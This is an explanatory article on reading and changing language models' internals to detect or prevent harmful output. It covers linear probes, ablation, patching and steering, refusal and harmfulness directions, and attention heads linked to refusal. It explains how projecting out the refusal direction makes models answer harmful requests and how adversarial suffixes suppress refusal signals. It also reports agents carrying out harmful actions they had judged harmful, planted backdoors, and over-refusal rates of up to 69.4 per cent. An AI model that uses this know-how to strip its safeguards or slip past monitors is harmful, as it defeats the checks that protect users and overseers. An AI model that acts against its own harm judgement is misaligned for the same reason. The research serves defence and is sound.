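# Monitoring and Changing Attention Heads and Layers to Stop Harmful Output from Language Models

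## How a language model writes, and what can be read or changed inside it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. These models still sometimes follow dangerous instructions, so companies put filters around them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, have also been looking for ways to detect or prevent harmful answers using these computations.

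Suppose a user asks a chat model how to build a bomb from household items, and the model's training fails to make it refuse. Software could still stop the answer at three points. A filter could block the prompt before the model writes anything. A second filter could check the finished response and withhold it. Or a program could inspect the model's internal state while it is writing, and either cut the response off or change what comes next.

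According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), simple filters on prompts and responses are fast but attackers get round them, while sophisticated filters hold up better but need more computing and add more delay. Neither kind changes the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published) can run it without the filter. They can also leave out software that only inspects the model's internal state. However, such software can run while the model is still writing. This matters because many chat products show words to the user as they are generated, so a check on the complete text comes too late.

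### Generating a response

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, that is, a list of numbers (the token's embedding). A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers. After the last layer the model converts each token's vector into one score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*:

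$$\text{logits}_i = \text{Unembed}\left(x_i^{(L+1)}\right), \qquad y_i = \text{softmax}(\text{logits}_i)$$

Here $x_i^{(L+1)}$ is the vector for the token at position $i$ after all $L$ layers, and $y_i$ holds the probabilities for the token that follows it. The software uses the probabilities at the last position to pick the next token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing one at random, weighted by probability. It then appends that token to the text and runs the computation again.

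A response of 300 tokens takes about 300 rounds of computation, and each round produces new activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer for a given token. The prompt's tokens have activations too, so software can look for signs of harm before the response begins and again at each new token.

### The residual stream, attention heads and neurons

For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it. They studied toy models with at most two layers. Full-sized models have the same additive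 structure, but it has mostly not been possible to explain what each of their parts does as clearly.

Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for each token up to and including the current one. It compares the query with the keys to get attention weights that sum to one, then uses those weights to mix the value vectors. This gives a short vector $z$ (often 64 or 128 numbers), which the head multiplies by its output matrix $W^O$ to bring it up to the full width of the stream. In the bomb request, a head at the last token might put much of its weight on "bomb" and so carry information about that word to where the answer starts.

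The other component is the MLP neuron, a unit in the layer's feed-forward part (the multi-layer perceptron). It reads the stream at one token, computes a number $a$ from it, and adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the stream. A neuron has no access to the other tokens. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) concludes that a neuron therefore cannot identify which word of a prompt is harmful, and can only transform what attention heads have already brought to its position.

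Put together, layer $\ell$ changes the stream $r$ like this:

$$r_{\ell} = r_{\ell-1} + \sum_{h} W^{O}_{\ell,h}\, z_{\ell,h} + \sum_{j} a_{\ell,j}\, w_{\ell,j}$$

The first sum runs over the heads in the layer and the second over its neurons. The separate terms for each head aren't visible in typical code, which stacks the outputs of all the heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that splitting this matrix into one block per head gives the same result, so each head makes its own contribution. When the equation is applied to every layer in turn, the stream at any depth equals the token's embedding plus everything the heads and neurons have added up to that point.

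One head's share can be measured because the stream $r$ is a sum of what each component writes to it. For a direction $d$ related to harm or refusal, the amount of $d$ in the stream is the dot product $d \cdot r$. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so this amount splits into one number per component. The head contributes $d \cdot W^O z$.

This number has two limitations. First, models rescale the stream before each step (layer normalisation) by a factor that depends on the whole vector. As Barez and colleagues explain, for any one input this roughly amounts to reweighting the contributions, so the split is still a good approximation. Second, and more seriously, the number covers only what the head adds directly. Later heads and neurons take the head's output as input and can amplify or cancel it.

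### Reading an activation with a linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from an activation. The usual kind is linear. For a yes-or-no property such as "harmful", with activation $h$, it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

where the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from training on labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

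Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Let the activation be $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, the weights $w = (0.8, 0.3, -0.4)$ and the offset $b = -0.5$. The weighted sum is $1.6 - 0.3 - 0.2 = 1.1$. Adding the offset gives 0.6, and $\sigma(0.6)$ is about 0.65, so the probe flags this token as harmful if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. A second activation, $(0.5, 1, 2)$, gives $-0.6$ after the offset, and $\sigma(-0.6)$ is about 0.35, so it isn't flagged at either threshold. A monitor consists of a probe, its threshold and the action that follows a flag. A streaming monitor repeats the calculation as the response grows.

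The additive equation also applies here. Suppose one head added $(1.5, 0, 0.5)$ to the first activation and the rest of the network added $(0.5, -1, 0)$. The head then accounts for 1.0 of the weighted sum of 1.1, and the rest of the network accounts for 0.1.

If a probe works well on new examples, the activation contains information that correlates with the label, in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. The later layers may not use that information. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because the model may hold it in a form that no weighted sum can recover. And a probe can score well by picking up something that merely tends to occur with the property. Barez and colleagues recommend the standard check of training the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is little evidence about the model.

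### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers have to interfere with a component to learn whether it matters to behaviour. Ablation removes a component's output, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many texts. If the behaviour then breaks down, it depended on something in that output, at least on the prompts tested. But ablation does not show which information was needed, because the output carries many things at once, such as the prompt's language, its topic and the fact that it is a question. If the behaviour doesn't change, that is only weak evidence that the component is unimportant, because other components can compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the head that normally performs a function. In one experiment they cite, the backup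 made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

Activation patching is more targeted. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, then copy a component's output from one run into the other. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts these techniques for non-experts, gives an example in which the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carries enough information about which landmark was named to shift the answer.

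An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. It does not always mean that the information was elsewhere, although *PatchLens* reads it that way. Heimersheim and Nanda give the counterexample of a behaviour that needs two heads working together, where restoring one head changes nothing while the other still carries the wrong input. If either head is enough on its own, breaking one changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore separate two experiments. Copying an activation from the working run into the broken one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying from the broken run into the working one tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Both results hold only for the kind of prompts that the researchers tried.

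Chu and colleagues found that ablating detection heads, whose attention shifts towards the harmful part of a request, weakened the refusal heads that help to produce the refusal. But both sets of heads might simply have depended on some earlier component, so the researchers used patching to test the link. They took pairs of prompts, one harmful and one neutral, that differed by a word, and swapped only the detection heads' output between the two runs. In five of six models, putting the neutral output into the harmful run closed between 19.5 and 34.6 per cent of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution. In the sixth, the widely used LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, it closed only 0.7 per cent.

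Steering changes a direction in the model's activations instead of a component. Researchers add a vector $v$, multiplied by a chosen strength $\alpha$, to the activation $h$ while the model runs: $h' = h + \alpha v$. Variants remove the direction from the activation or cap its strength. If the behaviour changes consistently, the direction can influence it. For example, Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal direction as the difference between average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts, and showed that adding it makes chat models refuse harmless requests. Steering cannot show that the model normally uses that direction to produce the behaviour, because a strong push may disturb several features at once or activate a pathway that normal text never uses. A vector that works on one set of prompts may also fail on another.

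### Counting harmful answers and false alarms

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or attacks that get a harmful answer. The safety rate is the share of harmful requests that get a response judged safe. The judge is usually another model, often a version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The two rates add up to 100 per cent when they are measured on the same prompts with the same judge, but papers use different prompts and judges, so their figures are rarely directly comparable.

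Arditi and colleagues score refusal and safety separately. The refusal score looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the safety score uses Llama Guard to judge whether the content is harmful. The distinction matters when altering a model's internals, because a model damaged so badly that it produces gibberish would probably still get a very high safety score.

A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Over-refusal is a model's refusal of a harmless request, and it is common even in unmodified models. Chu and colleagues gave six such models 1,000 harmless prompts that sound risky and measured refusals by counting refusal phrases. The models refused between 18.8 per cent (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and 69.4 per cent (LLaMA-2-7B-Chat) of the prompts.

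Even a small false-positive rate can also produce many false alarms. If 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, a monitor that catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will raise 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than one in eleven of its alarms will be correct.

### Information, cause and usefulness

Researchers make three claims about heads and layers that are easy to confuse. The first is that a component carries information about harm, and a good probe is enough to support this. The second is that the component causes the model's behaviour, and testing this requires ablation, patching or steering. The third is that changing the component is useful, and this requires evidence that the model gives fewer harmful answers under realistic attacks without refusing too many harmless requests or losing its other abilities.

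*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one that best steers the model. Sadeghi and Becker took three chat models from different families and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, and built a continuous range of directions for each concept. The range runs from the plain difference between the average activations of the two classes to a direction corrected for how widely texts within a class vary, which suits a classifier. They compared how well each direction detected the concept and how strongly it steered the model, holding the disturbance to neutral sentences constant so that no direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the plain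 difference than the direction that detected best. Neither concept is harmfulness, so the result applies to safety monitors only by analogy, but it is a good reason not to assume that a successful probe has also found the direction to change.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Decodability is Not Causality*, but their study deserves less weight because it is smaller and covers only one model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to deceive and had it answer "True" or "False" to factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of learned features, to list the features that a truth probe weighted most and those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only about 12 per cent were on both lists. Removing 16 of these shared features flipped 13 per cent of the answers, compared with 6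 per cent for 16 features that were only on the probe's list and 1 per cent for random ones.

Those flips also show that features can have a causal effect on a model's output even though removing them does not make the model more honest. On 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", regardless of which answer was correct. Accuracy had been 40 per cent and did not rise.

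A monitor that only raises an alarm needs only the first claim. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and others on models with a planted backdoor, which behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. Simple linear probes identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, though the examples used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Building the probes also required no knowledge of how the backdoor worked. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the probes worked because the activations for prompts with and without the trigger were so far apart that many different directions would have separated them. Harmful and harmless requests from ordinary users may be harder to separate.

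## Harmful topic, harmful intent, refusal and harmful output as separate signals

Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in several ways. They are more often about weapons, drugs or fraud, and a good answer would more often help somebody do damage. Chat models are more likely to refuse them, and if a model does answer, the answer is more likely to be dangerous. A probe that does well on typical prompts may be detecting any one of these differences.

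It helps to define four signals. A dangerous topic is a subject connected with harm to people, whatever the user wants to know about it. A harmful request is one where complying would materially help someone cause harm. A monitor can only estimate this from the text because it has no access to the user's intent. The tendency to refuse is a property of the model, so two models can differ on the same prompt. Harmful output is dangerous content in the text the model has written so far.

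### Four hard cases

| Case | Dangerous topic | Harmful request | Tendency to refuse | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" | Yes | No | Should be low | No |
| "Write a friendly note from a bank asking a customer to confirm her password" | No | Yes | May be low | Yes, if the model complies |
| "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" | Only the word "strangle" | No | High in Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No |
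| A request for a story about a chemist, where the answer drifts into working instructions | Slightly | No | Low | Only from the middle onwards |

A topic detector gets the first two cases wrong. It flags a question people ask to stay safe, and it lets through a phishing message because the wording is not alarming.

The third prompt is about a strangle, a way of trading options. Llama-3-8B-Instruct replied that it couldn't provide information on the subject. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found this example by running the model on XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words like "kill". A monitor that treats refusal as a sign of harm would raise a false alarm here.

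A monitor that reads only the prompt can't detect the story, because later tokens don't change the prompt's activations. The monitor has to read the response's tokens. It also has to distinguish harmful content from a harmful topic, because a model that explains why it won't describe a bomb is still writing about bombs.

### Deriving the refusal direction

Most work on these signals starts from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. Chat software wraps each user message in template tokens, fixed markers that show where the message ends and the reply begins. The markers after the message come last, so their activations can draw on the whole request. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and averaged the activations at each of these markers, separately for the two sets. For layer $l$ and position $i$:

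$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

The subtraction tends to cancel features that are equally common in both sets, such as a certain prompt length, and leaves those that differ consistently. This gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. The researchers then tried each candidate on 32 further prompts of each kind and kept the one that best switched refusal on and off while otherwise changing the model as little as possible.

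To induce refusal, they added the chosen vector $r$ to the activations at the layer it came from, at every token:

$$x' = x + r$$

To prevent refusal, they scaled $r$ to length one, written $\hat r$, and subtracted whatever amount of it each activation contained, at every layer and every token:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

For example, let $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $x = (2, 1, 3)$. Their dot product is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, so projection subtracts $2\hat r = (1.2, 1.6, 0)$ from $x$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6, 3)$, whose dot product with $\hat r$ is zero. The amount subtracted depends on each activation's component along $\hat r$, whereas addition shifts every activation by the same amount.

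Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Projecting the direction out made the models answer many of 100 harmful requests that they otherwise almost always refused. Adding it made them refuse many of 100 ordinary requests.

The size of the effect depended on the model and the setting. The researchers made an equivalent change to the models' parameters and tested them on a separate benchmark of 159 harmful requests. Qwen 7B's attack success rate rose from 7.0 to 79.2 per cent. Llama-2 7B's rose from zero to 22.6 per cent when the developer's default safety instructions preceded the request, but reached 79.9 per cent without them.

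These experiments show that the direction can control refusal, but not what it represents, because the harmful prompts differed from the harmless ones both in being harmful and in making the model refuse. In one of the paper's examples, Gemma 7B with the direction added was asked for the health benefits of yoga and declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The vector may have raised the model's internal estimate of danger, or it may have only pushed the model into refusing, and the model then wrote the sort of reason that usually follows a refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that what they call a refusal direction might stand for "harm" or "danger".

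### More than one refusal direction

Models also decline requests for reasons other than danger, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories of non-compliance, including hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, unsupported tasks and mistaken refusals. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to zero. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to each other than to the rest.

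Yet steering along any of these directions had much the same effect. The test set had 200 prompts, half of which the model should decline, and the researchers chose them so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. Depending on the direction, steering made Gemma refuse 92 to 100 per cent of the prompts it should decline and 93 to 100 per cent of the harmless ones, so overall accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent. Steering this strong would obscure almost any difference between directions, but Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at weaker settings. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. A direction derived from questions that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, and one derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

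Removing directions gave a less uniform result. On prompts that the models had refused, removing any one of the 11 single-category directions turned between 0 and 14 per cent of refusals into answers in Gemma, and between 14 and 39 per cent in Llama-3-8B. In Qwen-7B most had little effect, but three overturned about half of refusals or more. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories overturned most refusals in all three models (81 per cent in Gemma, 70 per cent in Llama and 87 per cent in Qwen). The paper also reports that removing the direction computed from general safety prompts nearly eliminated safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8 per cent of Gemma's refusals that it overturned.

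To explain the pattern, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the activations down into features. They found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, and a larger set specific to particular styles or subjects. If each category's direction is a different mix of these features, the directions can differ and still push the model towards refusing.

The single-direction view therefore still holds for controlling refusal in practice, since one direction built from a suitable mixture of prompts can remove most refusals and nearly any refusal-related direction can induce them. But the categories don't all share one direction, and a direction's ability to control refusal is not evidence that it measures harm.

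### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by studying prompts where one occurs without the other. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template that follows it. They had noticed that models refused harmful requests less often when the template markers after the instruction were removed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 96.0 to 58.9 per cent, and the rates of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2-7B-Instruct fell by about 15 and 17 percentage points.

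They then computed two average activations at each place, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. To score a new request, they measured which average its activation $h^l$ was closer to and averaged the result over all $L$ layers. At the last instruction token the score is:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(h^{l}, \mu^{l}_{\text{harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(h^{l}, \mu^{l}_{\text{harmless}}\right)\right]$$

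A positive score puts the request on the harmful side. The same calculation at the last template token gives a refusal score.

Harmful requests that the model had answered mostly fell on the harmful side at the last instruction token, but at the last template token they looked like ordinary accepted requests. Harmless requests that the model had refused showed the reverse pattern. These results held on average in all three models, though some individual requests went the other way.

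The difference between the two averages at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama-2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals for up to 94 per cent of these requests and the refusal direction for up to 100 per cent. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

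Both directions can cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task where they would have opposite effects. They appended a question to each prompt asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For harmless prompts, where the correct answer is "No", adding the harmfulness direction flipped the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful prompts, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. The refusal direction may partly favour negative words, so this test is weak evidence of what else it encodes. The harmfulness direction is better supported, because it changed the model's stated judgement both ways. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task to sort individual attention heads.

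Zhao and colleagues also found that refusal directions for different kinds of risk were very similar. The direction for hate and violence, for example, had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the others. Joad and colleagues' lower similarities don't necessarily contradict this, because they studied different models and their categories include incomplete questions and impossible tasks.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) points to the same separation. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the refusal rate fell from 25 per cent to zero, but the model's score on moral judgements barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). He also swapped parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests and found that refusal responded to a narrow harm signal, not to most of what the model used to judge right and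 wrong. He ran this full test only on OLMo-3. A smaller check suggested that Llama-3.1-8B's refusals draw on broader moral content, and that GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning can change whether it refuses, which complicates any attempt to steer reasoning models.

The signals for harmfulness and refusal also seem to arise at different stages of training. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts before this training, and did not get systematically better at it afterwards. But in all 18 pairs, the MLP layers pushed the output towards refusal words on harmful prompts much more strongly after training.

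Weng and colleagues qualify Zhao and colleagues' account of mistaken refusals. Across the models they examined, harmless prompts that the model refused had higher harmfulness scores than harmless prompts that it answered. On XSTest, the refused prompts still scored lower than plainly harmful requests. The two findings are compatible, since a prompt about strangling options can be on the harmless side of the boundary but closer to it than a prompt about cooking, perhaps because the alarming word raises its harmfulness score.

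### Why a refusal monitor misses informed compliance

*Compositional Unalignment*, a 2026 paper on models that take both images and text, sorts responses by whether they show awareness of the harm and whether they refuse. It calls a response "informed compliance" if it shows awareness of the danger but helps anyway. For activations, awareness has to mean something narrower, which is that a probe can read information about harm from them. A monitor would be most useful in cases of informed compliance, because the activations contain this information but the model has not refused.

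A monitor that raises an alarm when the refusal direction is strong at the start of the answer will correctly flag many harmful requests, because models refuse most of the plainly harmful ones. But the same signal helps to produce the refusal, so when it is strong, the model usually declines and gives no harmful answer. When a model complies with a harmful request, the signal has usually been weak, and the monitor raises no alarm. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, activations for refused requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, compared with −0.14 for accepted ones.

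A typical test can hide this weakness. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers the other 50. If the monitor flags all 950 refusals but only 5 of the answers, it has detected 95.5 per cent of the harmful requests but only 10 per cent of those that led to harmful output.

Attacks can cause this failure. Arditi and colleagues added an adversarial suffix, a string of text built to defeat refusal, to 128 harmful requests. In Qwen 1.8B, the signal along the refusal direction fell to about the level for harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high. They tested only one suffix on one small model, but Zhao and colleagues found weak refusal signals with several kinds of attack. In some cases, the harmfulness score stayed high.

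The argument also depends on informed compliance being real and reasonably common. *SafeDepth* (2026), which studies models that can run or skip individual layers, describes prompts that a probe at layer 16 strongly identified as harmful. Whether the model then refused depended on a single later decision about which layers to run. A strong harm signal therefore need not lead to refusal, but this result doesn't show how often a model complies despite such a signal when it runs every layer, as ordinary models do.

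*SEAM* (2026) offers behavioural evidence from computer-use agents, models that operate websites and applications for a user. The agents carried out between 18 and 51 per cent of the harmful actions they were offered. When asked separately about the same pages, they had answered "STOP" for between 81 and 89 per cent of the actions they carried out. They may have known the actions were harmful when they took them, or they may have formed that judgement only when asked. With reasoning turned off, 98.8 per cent of the harmful runs never mentioned the relevant fact before acting. With reasoning on, some agents wrote that there was a safety problem and went ahead anyway. A harm monitor might have caught those runs, but it might not have found a signal in the runs that never mentioned the relevant fact.

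Some attacks also weaken the model's recognition of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording could move a harmful request to the harmless side of their score. In Weng and colleagues' comparison, the attack with the lowest recognition scores had the highest success rate. Switching from a refusal signal to a harmfulness signal may not help much against such attacks.

The refusal signal can also help catch compliance. Weng and colleagues trained a classifier to choose, before the model began its answer, whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both to the prompt. They tested it across eight models on jailbreaks that had mostly worked before. Without a reminder, 96.0 per cent of the jailbreaks succeeded. The classifier cut this to 39.9 per cent using the recognition signal alone, 37.2 per cent using the refusal signal alone and 35.2 per cent using both. The refusal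 signal worked because the classifier had learned from examples of compliance what a failing refusal looks like. A monitor that treats strong refusal as a sign of harm can't detect this. Of the harmless prompts that the models had previously refused, they still refused 55.7 per cent when the classifier used both signals, compared with 67.5 per cent when it used the refusal signal alone.

Zhao and colleagues tested a detector based only on their harmfulness score on harmful requests that the models had accepted. For Llama-2, it caught 93.9 per cent of these requests, while Llama Guard 3 caught 45.5 per cent. The corresponding figures were 59.3 and 37.3 per cent for Llama-3, and 54.6 and 59.4 per cent for Qwen2. The harmfulness score needs no second model and can be computed before the model starts to answer, but Zhao and colleagues warn that it can fail on prompts unlike those used to build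 it.

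## Attention heads that respond to harmful requests or produce refusals

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so researchers want to know how that representation normally leads to a refusal. They study attention heads because only heads can carry information from the words of a request to the token where the answer begins. Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and most have little to do with safety. Researchers usually score every head and study the highest-scoring ones. The score can measure where a head attends, what it writes to the residual stream, or how much disabling it changes the model's behavior.

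### Where a head attends

Chu and colleagues look for detection heads with 51 pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible. In one pair, "Explain how to make a bomb using everyday items" becomes the same sentence with "model" in place of "bomb". Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, let $A_t$ be the attention weight from the last token of the harmful prompt to the token at position $t$, let $A'_t$ be the corresponding weight in the neutral prompt, and let $T$ be the set of positions where the two prompts differ. The detection score is the average over all pairs of

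$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(A_t - A'_t\right)$$

Suppose a head puts 0.42 of its attention on "bomb" and 0.07 on "model". This pair contributes the difference, 0.35. A second pair, with weights of 0.30 and 0.10, contributes 0.20. A third pair differs in two tokens, with attention differences of 0.20 and 0.04, so it contributes their average, 0.12. The head's score is $(0.35 + 0.20 + 0.12)/3$, or about 0.22. A second head might put 0.60 on "bomb" and 0.58 on "model", with similarly small differences in the other pairs. It scores only about 0.02, although it attends to "bomb" more strongly than the first head, because it attends to the object in the sentence whatever that object is.

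The score measures where a head attends but not what it then passes on, so a high-scoring head might attend to "bomb" and copy only the fact that it is a noun. The pairs also treat harm as a property of single words, so the score would miss a head that helped the model recognise a phishing message with no alarming word in it.

### What a head writes

To find refusal heads, Chu and colleagues use the model's answers to the same pairs. The harmful prompt typically produces a refusal $y_{\text{harm}}$ and the neutral one a helpful answer $y_{\text{neut}}$. They average the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, written $\bar r_\ell(y)$, and take the mean difference as the refusal direction for that layer:

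$$d_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_\ell(y_{\text{harm}}) - \bar r_\ell(y_{\text{neut}})\big]$$

Arditi and colleagues computed their direction from activations on the prompt, whereas this one comes from the text of the answer. A head's score is the dot product of $d_\ell$ with what the head writes, averaged over the refusals and their tokens:

$$c_{\ell,h} = \mathbb{E}_{y_{\text{harm}}}\left[\left\langle \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} W^O_{\ell,h}\, z_{\ell,h,t},\; d_\ell \right\rangle\right]$$

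This formula doesn't subtract what the head writes during helpful answers, so a head that always writes along $d_\ell$ can score well. Chu and colleagues' own measurements suggest this happens to some extent. At the last token of the prompt, the refusal heads of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat contributed 0.235 to the refusal direction on harmful prompts and 0.148 on neutral ones. The gap was much wider in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where they contributed 0.976 on harmful prompts and 0.259 on neutral ones.

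Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, score heads before the answer starts. They take each head's output $O_h$ at the last token of the prompt and project it on Arditi and colleagues' direction $r$:

$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

The ranking uses the absolute value of the dot product, so a head that pushes strongly against refusal ranks as high as one that pushes equally strongly towards it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes heads in reasoning models that push against refusal.

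Both projections miss a head in an early layer that starts the process leading to refusal but writes nothing along the refusal direction itself. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, try to include such heads by tracing the direction backwards. A head writes $W^O z$ to the stream, and

$$\langle W^O z,\, r\rangle = \langle z,\, (W^O)^{\top} r\rangle$$

so $(W^O)^{\top} r$ is the direction inside the head that adds to refusal. Multiplying it by the transpose of the head's value matrix gives the corresponding direction in the head's input. Adding these up over a layer's heads gives a new target for the layer below, and so on down to the first layer. The trace leaves out layer normalisation and the MLPs, so it is only an approximation of how early heads influence refusal.

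### What changes when a head is disabled

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, start from ablation instead. Their Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after they disable a head. For a harmful request $q$, with $\theta$ the intact model and $\theta \setminus h$ the model without head $h$:

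$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(q;\theta)\,\|\,p(q;\theta \setminus h)\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{p'(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the next token can only be "Sorry", with probability 0.9, or "Sure", with 0.1. If ablation makes them equally likely, the score is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. If ablation instead raises "Sorry" to 0.99, the score is still positive, at about 0.14. A high score therefore shows that the head affects the next token, but not necessarily that it supports refusal. Zhou and colleagues argue that when a model starts out almost certain to refuse, nearly any change moves it towards compliance. *SafeSeek* (2026) restates Ships as the average fall in the probability of refusing, with rises counted as zero. That version would avoid the problem, but it differs from the original paper's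 formula.

A head that matters for one request may not matter for others, so Zhou and colleagues also define a score for a whole set of requests $Q$. They stack the final activations for all the requests into a matrix and extract its main patterns with singular value decomposition, a standard technique for summarising a matrix by a few directions. They do this for the intact model and for the model without the head, and add up the angles between the two sets of patterns, $U_\theta$ and $U_{\mathcal A}$:

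$$\text{Ships}(Q, h) = \sum_{r} \cos^{-1}\!\big(\sigma_r(U_\theta, U_{\mathcal A})\big)$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is 1 when the two patterns in a pair coincide, giving an angle of zero, and 0 when they are at right angles. This version also ignores the sign of the change, but it is faster than generating a full response after disabling each head in turn. The researchers estimated that doing so would take about 850 hours on one high-end graphics processor, while their method took six.

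Heads may also matter only in combination. The search algorithm Sahara, from the same paper, builds a group one head at a time. In each round it tests every remaining head together with those already chosen and keeps the one that gives the highest score. Choosing three heads out of 1,024 this way takes about 3,000 trials, while testing every possible trio would take about 178 million. Because the search is greedy, it can miss two heads that have no effect separately but a large effect together.

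### Refusal depends on few heads, but "few" varies

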